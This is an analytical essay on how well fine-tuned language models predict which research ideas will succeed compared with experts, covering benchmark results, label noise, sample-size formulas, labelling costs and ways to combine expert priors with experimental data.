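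| Test | Experts | Best model | Coin tosses | Margin for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 NLP pairs | 48.9% (majority), 60.0% (best per topic) | 64.4% | 25% | ±14 |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 published pairs | Not tested | 77% | 25% | ±2 |
| Wen and colleagues, 33 unpublished pairs | Not tested | 63.6% | 25% | ±16 |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 NLP pairs | Not tested | 77.1% | 25% | ±3 |
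| Mule and colleagues, 705 pairs from other fields | Not tested | 49.1% | 25% | ±4 |
| Tong and colleagues, 1,000 citation pairs | Not tested | 82.7% | 25% | ±2 |
| Bansal and colleagues, direction of 269 changes | Not tested | 82% | 50% | ±5 |
| Baig and colleagues, 92 pairs of proposals | 77% | 60% | 50% | ±10 |

Some margins of error should be wider because the pairs aren't independent. Mule and colleagues made their 869 test pairs from fewer than 700 ideas, so if the model misjudges one idea, it can get several pairs wrong.

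The model of Wen and colleagues judged seven more pairs correctly than the majority vote did. The comparison between them depends only on the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 23 such pairs, with the model right on 15 and the majority vote right on 8. Flipping a fair coin 23 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this result leaves real doubt about which is better.

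If experts are known to be right 60% of the time and a learner's true accuracy is 65%, a test needs about 750 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice, the experts' accuracy also has to be estimated from a test, which raises the number. When both judge the same pairs, the test needs about 940 pairs if exactly one of them is right on 30% of the pairs, and about 1,470 if their mistakes are unrelated.

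### Wrong labels in the test

Wrong labels make a good judge look worse in a test, just as they make a good rule look worse in training. If a share η of the labels are wrong at random, a judge with true accuracy *p* appears to score

η + (1−2η)*p*.

When noise reverses the results of 20% of pairs (η = 0.2), a judge who is right 80% of the time appears to score 68%, and one who guesses still scores 50%. The noise multiplies one judge's lead over another by the signal factor (1 − 2η, or 0.6 here), so a true lead of 5 points appears as 3, and detecting it takes about 2,100 pairs instead of 750.

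Solving the formula for *p* corrects the score for wrong labels. If 10% of the labels in the NLP test are wrong, the model's score rises from 64.4% to 68%, while the experts' score falls from 48.9% to 48.6%. Wrong labels therefore can't explain why the experts did no better than chance.

The correction assumes that labels are equally unreliable on easy and hard pairs, which is seldom true. Suppose half the pairs are near-ties, where 40% of labels are wrong and the judge can only guess. The other half have perfect labels, and the judge gets 90% of them right. The judge's accuracy is 70% whether measured against the true answers or the noisy labels, because guessing scores 50% against either. The correction, using the average error rate of 20%, would raise this to 83%. The closest pairs of research ideas have the most wrong labels and are also the hardest to judge, so the corrected figure is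 better read as an upper limit.

Bansal and colleagues avoid part of the problem by also scoring their models without the changes that hardly affected the result, because the direction of such small effects may depend on how the data happened to be split. Without these changes, every model's accuracy rose. They also had a second model implement the same ideas, and 58 of the 66 results changed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation, so which model writes the code seldom decides the label on small tasks like these.

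### What the trained models may be using

Wen and colleagues describe their gain as eliciting a capability, meaning that training on 6,000 results brought out knowledge GPT-4.1 already had. Their comparison with GPT-3.5 supports this, since the same pairs improved that older and weaker model only from 45.0% to 53.7%. On the leaderboard pairs of Mule and colleagues, Qwen3-8B reached 77.1%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, reached 56.5%. Tong and colleagues found a similar difference on citations, with 76.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 57.9% for the same Llama. Since the labels were the same within each comparison, earlier training must account for much of the final score.

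Some of the gain also comes from answering more consistently. The smallest model that Tong and colleagues trained started at 5.3%, far below chance, so it must have been answering mostly by position. It finished at 61.9%, and learning to give the same answer in both orders would have produced much of that increase.

Memorization could also explain the leaderboard result. Mule and colleagues kept training and test ideas separate, but both came from the same years. Qwen3's original training data could have included the test papers, and fine-tuning could have taught it to use what it had memorized. Wen and colleagues' cut-off date largely rules this out for their pairs.

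Those pairs have a different weakness, because they come from comparisons within papers, where the new method usually beats the methods it is compared with. A model that can tell which description is the new method could score well without judging either idea. To check for this, Wen and colleagues split the pairs by whether the newer idea won, the older one won, or both appeared within three months of each other. Accuracy was similar in all three groups, whereas a model relying on novelty would have failed on the second. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on the model's predictions.

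Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as a preference for more mathematical ideas, and kept the 289 they could test. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right idea and 68.5% on pairs where it pointed to the wrong one. They cleared 255 of the shortcuts because accuracy on the misleading pairs stayed above 62%, a lenient threshold for a model that scores 77% overall. When the shortcut was to prefer ideas built around new conceptual frameworks, accuracy fell from 81.6% on the helpful pairs to 61.2% on the misleading ones. For ideas tailored to a specific task, it fell from 80.6% to 62.0%. Such ideas may really work better, which could explain part of these drops, because exceptions are harder to predict. But the tests examine one feature at a time, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out reliance on misleading features.

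The unpublished ideas are the best check on whether the model benefits from authors' habit of publishing successes, because other researchers carried them out and the failures stayed in the data. The model scored 63.6% on these ideas and 77% on published pairs. The lower score is consistent with such a benefit, but with only 33 unpublished pairs, the difference could also be chance.

Leaderboards have a similar problem, because later methods tend to score higher. Nearly all the models that Mule and colleagues trained tended to pick the newer idea in the pairs with the largest gaps, and one model's explanations cited an idea's recency, although the descriptions contained no dates. The researchers reply that recent ideas are often stronger, which is true of a leaderboard built up over years but doesn't help a laboratory choose between two proposals written in the same week. Rewording the winning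 idea hardly changed the results, so the models weren't relying on particular phrases.

The remaining explanation is that the experts could have done better under other conditions. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and received a flat $50 for their topic, with no bonus for accuracy. Researchers choosing their own next project would think for longer and know the area better. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements between their raters to a rater misreading the proposal, which suggests that quick judgments understate what researchers can do. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, partly addresses this by matching its human forecasters to their own specialties. However, the A/B testers were no more accurate when they felt sure, and most of the NLP experts had published on the topic they were judging.

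Only a larger test that gave experts more time would show how much their haste mattered. If five experts each judged 750 pairs at nine minutes per pair, the work would take about 570 hours and cost roughly $68,000 at $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for expert pay. At an hour per pair, it would cost about $450,000.

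## Computing the number of results needed to overtake experts

One way to measure an expert's knowledge is to count the experimental results a person without it would need to do equally well. For a single question, such as how often a certain kind of idea works, the count may be a few dozen. For comparing many kinds of ideas, a rough estimate with unchecked labels is about 1,100 to 46,000 results. The range is wide because how fast the learner's error falls and how much systematic error the labels contain are both unknown.

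### What an expert's belief is worth

Suppose an expert believes that about 30% of changes to optimizers work. Statisticians often write such a belief as a Beta(*s*, *f*) distribution, which treats it as the result of seeing *s* successes and *f* failures. They call the total, *s* + *f*, the prior effective sample size. A Beta(3, 7) belief counts as 10 observations. If 20 new experiments give 10 successes, the updated estimate is (3 + 10)/(10 + 20), or 43%. A Beta(30, 70) belief also starts at 30%, but it counts as 100 observations, so the same experiments raise the estimate only to 33%.

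Few experts think in Beta distributions, but they can give a range for a probability, which can be converted into an equivalent number of cases. *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 1989) describes how three children's heart specialists gave ranges for nearly 1,000 probabilities. They expected 30% to 40% of babies with one heart defect to make a grunting sound. If that range means one standard error either side of 35%, it is as precise as an estimate from 0.35 × 0.65/0.05², or 91, real cases. Seven of the next 19 babies with the defect grunted, which moved the estimate only to 35.5%. The conversion depends heavily on what the range means, which nobody had specified. A 95% range would have counted as about 350 cases.

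Someone who ignores the expert and averages *n* observations has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of one observation. If the expert's squared error is τ², the data overtake the expert after about

σ²/τ²

observations. For a true success rate of 30%, σ² is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. An expert who is off by 10 percentage points has a τ² of 0.01, so 21 observations are enough. An expert who is off by 5 points holds out for 84. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the learner corrects for this, the 21 observations become 65.

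When an expert's stated uncertainty is accurate, the two ways of counting agree, and data overtake a Beta(*s*, *f*) belief after *s* + *f* observations on average. The counts differ when the expert is overconfident, because the effective sample size measures how narrow a belief is, not how close it is to the true rate. For example, an expert's belief that the rate is 30% to 40% has an effective sample size of 91, but if the true rate is 50%, 11 observations would give a better estimate.

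*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) measured both quantities for language models told to answer as experts. On questions about proportions, the small model Mistral 7B was sometimes as confident as if it had seen more than 1,000 observations. In a separate test, the models described typical December weather in 25 cities, and the researchers counted how many weather records a simple statistical model needed to predict the weather better than the language models did. In many cases the answer was two, the minimum for calculating a spread. The language models dated from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well do better. The same check would work on human researchers and needs only a set of results they haven't seen.

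### From one quantity to a judge of ideas

A judge of research ideas has to get many such quantities right at once, so the calculation uses excess error instead of squared error. Let *E* be the experts' excess error and *F* the error floor, which systematic errors in the labels put under the learner. In the slow regime, where the best possible judge is close to guessing on many pairs, the learner's excess error after *n* labels is roughly

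*F* + √(*d* / (*J*²*n*)),

where *d* is the effective dimension and *J* the signal factor. In the fast regime, where the best possible judge is seldom close to guessing, it is roughly

*F* + *d* / (*J*²*n*).

The crossing point *n*\* is the *n* at which this equals *E*:

- slow regime: *n*\* = *d* / (*J*²(*E* − *F*)²)
- fast regime: *n*\* = *d* / (*J*²(*E* − *F*))

If *F* is at least as large as *E*, there is no crossing point.

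These are scaling estimates. Learning theory supports the way the number of results needed grows with each quantity, but the constants in the true formulas are unknown for this problem, and no theorem covers research ideas in particular. The table sets the constants to 1, *d* to 50 and *E* to 10 points. An *E* of 10 points would fit experts who pick the better idea in 70% of pairs when the best possible judge would pick it in 80%.

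| Flip rate | Slow, no floor | Slow, floor of 5 points | Fast, no floor | Fast, floor of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 17% | 11,500 | 45,900 | 1,150 | 2,300 |
| 20% | 13,900 | 55,600 | 1,390 | 2,780 |
| 30% | 31,250 | 125,000 | 3,125 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 125,000 | 500,000 | 12,500 | 25,000 |

The flip rate is the easiest of these inputs to measure, but the regime and the floor can have a larger effect on the number of results needed. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 25%, the plausible range for unchecked results from papers, multiplies that number by 2.6. The choice of regime changes it by a factor of 10. A floor of 5 points quadruples the slow figure because it halves the distance between the experts' error and the lowest error the learner can reach. A floor of 8 points multiplies the slow figure by 25.

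*E* is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the accuracy of the best possible judge, which nobody has measured. If experts are right on 70% of pairs and the best possible judge would be right on 90%, *E* is 20 points. At a flip rate of 17%, this larger gap lowers the slow estimate from 11,500 to 2,900. The NLP researchers whom Wen and colleagues tested did no better than chance as a group. If their true accuracy was 50% and the best possible judge would score 80%, *E* is 30 points and the slow estimate is about 1,300.

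The constant could be far from 1 in either direction. For the learner in the Bradley-Terry calculations that fits weights for 50 features, large-sample theory gives an error of about 9% after 1,000 comparisons, so the learner needs roughly 800 to reach 10%. Luck reverses 22% of those comparisons on average, and at that flip rate the slow formula gives 16,000 comparisons and the fast one 1,600. A learner that starts with exactly the right features can therefore need a twentieth of what the slow formula gives. But Angluin and Laird's guarantee for a million candidate rules requires about 2.5 times as many labels as the slow formula does, if the logarithm of the number of rules is used for *d*.

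### Results that share their mistakes

Both formulas assume that every label is separate evidence. In practice, results come in groups that share a codebase, a benchmark or a team, and whatever went wrong in one is likely to have gone wrong in others. If the groups have *m* results each, and the errors of any two results in a group have correlation *r*, then *n* results are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

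independent ones. Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect. The same arithmetic limited the value of repeated runs with shared settings. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so a learner that needs 13,900 independent labels would need about 93,000 of these.

The 11,488 leaderboard pairs of Mule and colleagues are a real example. They come from 724 leaderboards, or about 16 pairs per leaderboard. The 10,619 training pairs contain at most 2,893 ideas, so the average idea appears in at least seven pairs. If one lucky run makes an idea's recorded score too high, the idea may wrongly win several of its pairs.

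Nobody has measured the correlation in this dataset. If it were 0.3, groups of 16 would have a divisor of 5.5, and the training pairs would be worth about 1,900 independent ones. Even this may be too high, because group sizes vary. A leaderboard with 20 ideas offers 190 possible pairs and one with 5 ideas offers only 10, so most pairs probably come from large groups. As a group grows, its worth approaches 1/*r*, or 3.3 independent results. At that correlation, 724 leaderboards could never be worth more than about 2,400 independent results, and going beyond that limit would require more leaderboards rather than more pairs from the same ones.

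A team can estimate *r* from a trained learner's mistakes. Suppose the learner is wrong on 25% of test pairs. If its mistakes were independent, then given two pairs from the same leaderboard, it would be wrong on both 6.25% of the time. If it is actually wrong on both 12% of the time, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.0625)/(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.3.

### What the labels cost

The cheapest experiments in Wang and colleagues' records, which changed how a finished model runs, took about 16 H100 hours each, or $40 at $2.50 an hour. At the other extreme, researchers in Wen and colleagues' last test spent 103 hours carrying out each unpublished idea. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for expert time, each result costs about $12,300, excluding computing costs.

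Careful work should produce fewer wrong labels, so the table assumes flip rates of 30% for the cheap experiments and 10% for the expensive ones. It also assumes that *d* is 50, *E* is 10 points and there is no floor.

| | Cheap experiments | Expensive experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one label | $40 | $12,300 |
| Cost of one clean label's worth | $250 | $19,200 |
| Labels needed, slow regime | 31,250 | 7,800 |
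| Total cost, slow regime | $1.25 million | $96 million |
| Total cost, fast regime | $125,000 | $9.6 million |

Cheap experiments are 77 times as cost-effective as expensive ones, and would still be nearly 50 times as cost-effective if the expensive ones were never wrong. Their main weakness is that an idea that helps in a small, quick test may not help in a full project. In the slow regime, cheap experiments remain more cost-effective until this mismatch raises the lowest error the learner can reach to almost 9 points. If that minimum is 10 points, the learner cannot overtake experts using cheap experiments on any budget.

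Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. A judge trained on cheap experiments would cost $1.25 million, about as much as 100 of the expensive projects. By their reasoning, a laboratory would recover that money by avoiding about 100 projects that were going to fail, provided that the judge's skill carries over from the cheap experiments to the expensive ones.

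Published results cost less than either. Wen and colleagues paid their annotators a base rate of $5 to check a pair against its paper. If checking removes the recording mistakes and leaves a flip rate of 8% from random variation, the slow formula requires 7,100 pairs, which would cost about $35,000 to check once. The supply of papers and the shortage of published failures both limit this approach, and the shortage also adds to the floor.

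### Reading the effective dimension from a learning curve

A team can infer *d* for research judgment by training the same learner on larger and larger sets of results. Suppose a fifth of the training labels are wrong, and the learner is wrong on 40% of new pairs after training on 4,000 labels and on 30% after training on 16,000. These error rates are corrected for wrong labels in the test.

In the slow regime, the error follows *L* + *k*/√*n*, where *L* is the error the curve approaches as *n* grows. The two measurements give *L* = 20% and *k* = 12.6. Since *k*² = *d*/*J*², *d* is about 58. In the fast regime, the error follows *L* + *k*/*n*, and the same two measurements give *L* = 26.7% and *d* = 192.

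The number of labels needed depends heavily on which curve is right. The learner would overtake experts who are wrong on 28% of pairs after 25,000 labels on the slow curve and 40,000 on the fast one. If the experts are wrong on only 26%, it would need 44,000 labels on the slow curve and would never overtake them on the fast one, which has already flattened out by 16,000 labels. Training on 64,000 labels could show which curve is right, since the slow curve predicts an error of 25% and the fast one 27.5%, but telling those apart would take a test of several thousand pairs.

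*L* combines the best possible judge's own mistakes with the learner's floor, and we can't separate the two using the curve alone. We don't need to separate them to find the crossing point, because the learner only has to make fewer mistakes than the experts on the same pairs. A team with a good learning curve can extend it directly, without estimating *E*, *F*, *d* and *J* separately.

Tong and colleagues' learning curves for predicting citations have neither shape. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same number of points. This trend has to end because accuracy can't pass 100%, but while it lasts, no single *d* describes the learner. One explanation is that larger datasets let a model learn rarer patterns, so the number of things it estimates keeps growing. If research results behave the same way, a *d* measured on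 5,000 labels will be too low to predict accuracy at 50,000.

Tong and colleagues also trained models on computer-science papers alone, which supply about a tenth of their 720,341 pairs. The largest Qwen3 model trained this way scored 82.7% on computer science and 70.9% on physics. Training on every field, including physics, raised these scores to 83.5% and 81.2%. Since pairs from other fields added less than a point in computer science, *n* should count mainly machine-learning results for a laboratory that wants a judge of machine-learning ideas.

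### How pretraining lowers it

A learner with no prior knowledge would have to learn from its labels what a loss function is, which benchmarks are nearly solved, and which kinds of change tend to interact. A pretrained language model has already learned much of this from text, so it only needs training on outcomes to learn which parts of that knowledge are relevant to success. If 200 features of a description might matter and pretraining narrows them to 10, the learner needs a twentieth as many labels.

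This would explain why training on Wen and colleagues' 6,000 pairs greatly improved GPT-4.1 but barely helped the older GPT-3.5. It also fits the results of Tong and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the same kind of citation labels. Accuracy rose steadily from 61.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% with 32 billion. If *d* were simply the number of parameters, the larger models should have needed far more data to do as well. Instead, *d* seems to depend on how much a model still has to learn after pretraining. If a model has memorized the papers behind a test, though, the *d* estimated from its learning curve will be too low for new ideas.

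### Comparison with training sets that worked

The training sets that have produced useful judges are about the predicted size. Wen and colleagues used 6,000 pairs, and Mule and colleagues used 10,619. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) includes a model trained on 3,368 pairs from management research, although its labels record how institutions treated the work rather than how experiments turned out. All three sizes fall between 1,150 and 45,900, the predicted range for a flip rate of 17%.

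This agreement is weak evidence for the formula. The example used a *d* of 50 for convenience, and 10 or 500 would have been just as defensible. If we allow for those values, and for constants as far from 1 as in the two checks above, the range widens to between about 100 and over a million results. Almost any dataset a research team could assemble would fall within it.

The sizes of the training sets also reflect how many pairs the researchers could collect, and a set that worked may have been much larger than necessary. Most of these projects didn't test whether their learner had overtaken anyone, and only Wen and colleagues compared theirs with experts on experimental outcomes, using 45 pairs. A better check would be to train one learner on 500, 2,000 and 8,000 results, test it each time against the same experts on a large set of pairs, and see whether it overtakes them at the number of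 results the formula predicts.

### Starting from what experts know

One could object that a learner doesn't have to compete with the experts, since it can start with their judgment and use results to correct it. The objection is right about how a laboratory should build a judge. Existing judges already start this way, because a language model pretrained on papers has absorbed much of what researchers think before it sees any outcome labels.

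For a single quantity, the best way to combine the expert's estimate with the data is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error. This assumes that the expert's error is independent of the errors in the data and that the sizes of both are known. At the crossing point, the expert and the data are equally accurate, so combining them halves the squared error. In the example with 21 observations, this reduces the typical error from 10 points to 7.

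In practice nobody knows the size of the expert's error in advance. Besson, Le Pennec and Allassonnière (2019), in *Learning from Both Experts and Data*, worked on this problem for a tool that helps diagnose rare diseases. Doctors could estimate how common each symptom was, but there were few records of which symptoms occurred together. Their method lets the data decide how much to trust the doctors:

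1. Estimate the frequencies from the data alone.
2. Calculate a confidence radius, a distance from this estimate within which the truth almost certainly lies.
3. If the experts' estimate is inside the radius, use it unchanged.
4. If it is outside, start from the data and move towards the experts' estimate until reaching the edge of the radius.

Suppose experts think 30% of ideas of a certain kind work, and 50 of 100 experiments succeed. The 95% radius is about 10 points, so the method moves 10 points from 50% towards 30% and gives 40%. If 300 of 600 experiments succeed, the radius is 4 points and the method gives 46%. If only 10 of 20 succeed, the radius is 22 points. The experts' 30% is within 22 points of 50%, so the method gives 30%.

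Besson and colleagues prove that if the truth lies within the confidence radius of the data, the error of this estimate is at most twice the radius and at most twice the experts' error. The first bound holds because the truth and the estimate are both within one radius of the data, so they are at most two radii apart. For the second, the estimate is the closest point to the experts within one radius of the data, so it can't be further from them than the truth is. Going from the truth to the experts and then to the estimate therefore covers at most twice the experts' error.

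In simulations with 128 and 512 possible combinations of symptoms, the method dropped bad expert estimates fairly quickly and kept good ones. With moderate amounts of data, combining the expert estimates with the data was sometimes better than using either alone. But the proven radius was too cautious, so the researchers used a smaller one that is based on a conjecture and isn't covered by the guarantee. They also admit that their simulated diseases suited their way of filling in what the doctors hadn't specified. The method estimates a list of frequencies, which is simpler than judging new ideas from descriptions.

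*Informed Censoring* (Albrecher and Bladt, 2022) shows when expert input stops being useful. It studies open insurance claims, whose final cost an expert can guess. Using these guesses reduces an estimate's variance but usually adds bias. The variance shrinks as 1/*n*, while the squared bias, which also counts toward the squared error, doesn't shrink. Suppose expert input halves the variance of one observation from 0.21 to 0.105 and adds a bias of 0.05. The estimates with and without expert input then have equal squared error at 0.105/0.05² = 42 observations, and with more observations the estimate without it is better. A learner that keeps giving expert opinion a fixed weight will therefore eventually do worse than one that never used it.

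The simplest approach for a learner that judges ideas is to add the experts' rating of each idea as one more feature, which raises *d* from 50 to 51. The learner can then match the experts by putting all its weight on that feature. It should start there and change the weights only as the results require, because fitting all 51 freely to a few hundred results could make it worse than the experts. At nine minutes a pair, one expert's opinion costs about $18, or $180,000 for 10,000 pairs.

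Asking experts which features matter could take much less effort than asking them to rate every idea. In *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2016), a program had only 10 training examples and up to 200 features, of which 10 were relevant. It asked a simulated expert about one feature at a time, each time choosing the question that should improve its predictions most. This produced good predictions even with 200 features, whereas 50 answers about randomly chosen features still left a large error. Answers about how much a feature mattered helped more than answers about whether it mattered. The simulated expert was right about relevance 95% of the time, and the program was given that rate. Real researchers may be less reliable, and the program would have to estimate how much less.

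### The cost of a confident mistake

Starting from experts' estimates is risky when the experts are confident but wrong. If the true rate is 50%, a learner that starts from the expert whose range of 30% to 40% counts as 91 imaginary cases will still be about 5 points too low after 182 real results. A learner with no prior would typically be within 5 points after 100.

Certainty is worse still, because a belief of exactly 0% counts as an infinite number of cases and no amount of data can change it. The heart specialists were reliable on the whole. Of the 297 events to which they gave a chance of 41% to 50%, 44% happened. But they also gave a chance of zero to 3,210 possible events in the test cases, and 74 of those happened. For one group of 21 babies, they were certain that the main problem would be a heart murmur without other symptoms, but this was true of only 11. Spiegelhalter and colleagues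 suggest this was partly because the doctors had in mind what a specialist hospital would find, while the data came from telephone calls with other hospitals. A similar mismatch would arise if researchers judged how ideas work in large models but the labels came from small ones.

They proposed reading every 0% as a range of 0% to 4%. Under the same conversion as before, that range is equivalent to 49 cases, few enough for real results to outweigh. The method of Besson and colleagues offers similar protection because it drops an expert's estimate once the data clearly contradict it.

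Neither remedy works without data on the ideas that the experts reject. Women gave birth in the hospital whatever the doctors believed, but researchers in a laboratory choose their own experiments. If they are sure that a family of methods never works, they won't test it, and the learner will inherit their belief with no results to correct it. To avoid this, they need to set aside part of the budget for ideas that the experts expect to fail. Suppose experts put the success rate of such a family at 2% and it is really 20%. Then 20 experiments would produce at least two successes 93% of the time, compared with 6% if the experts were right.
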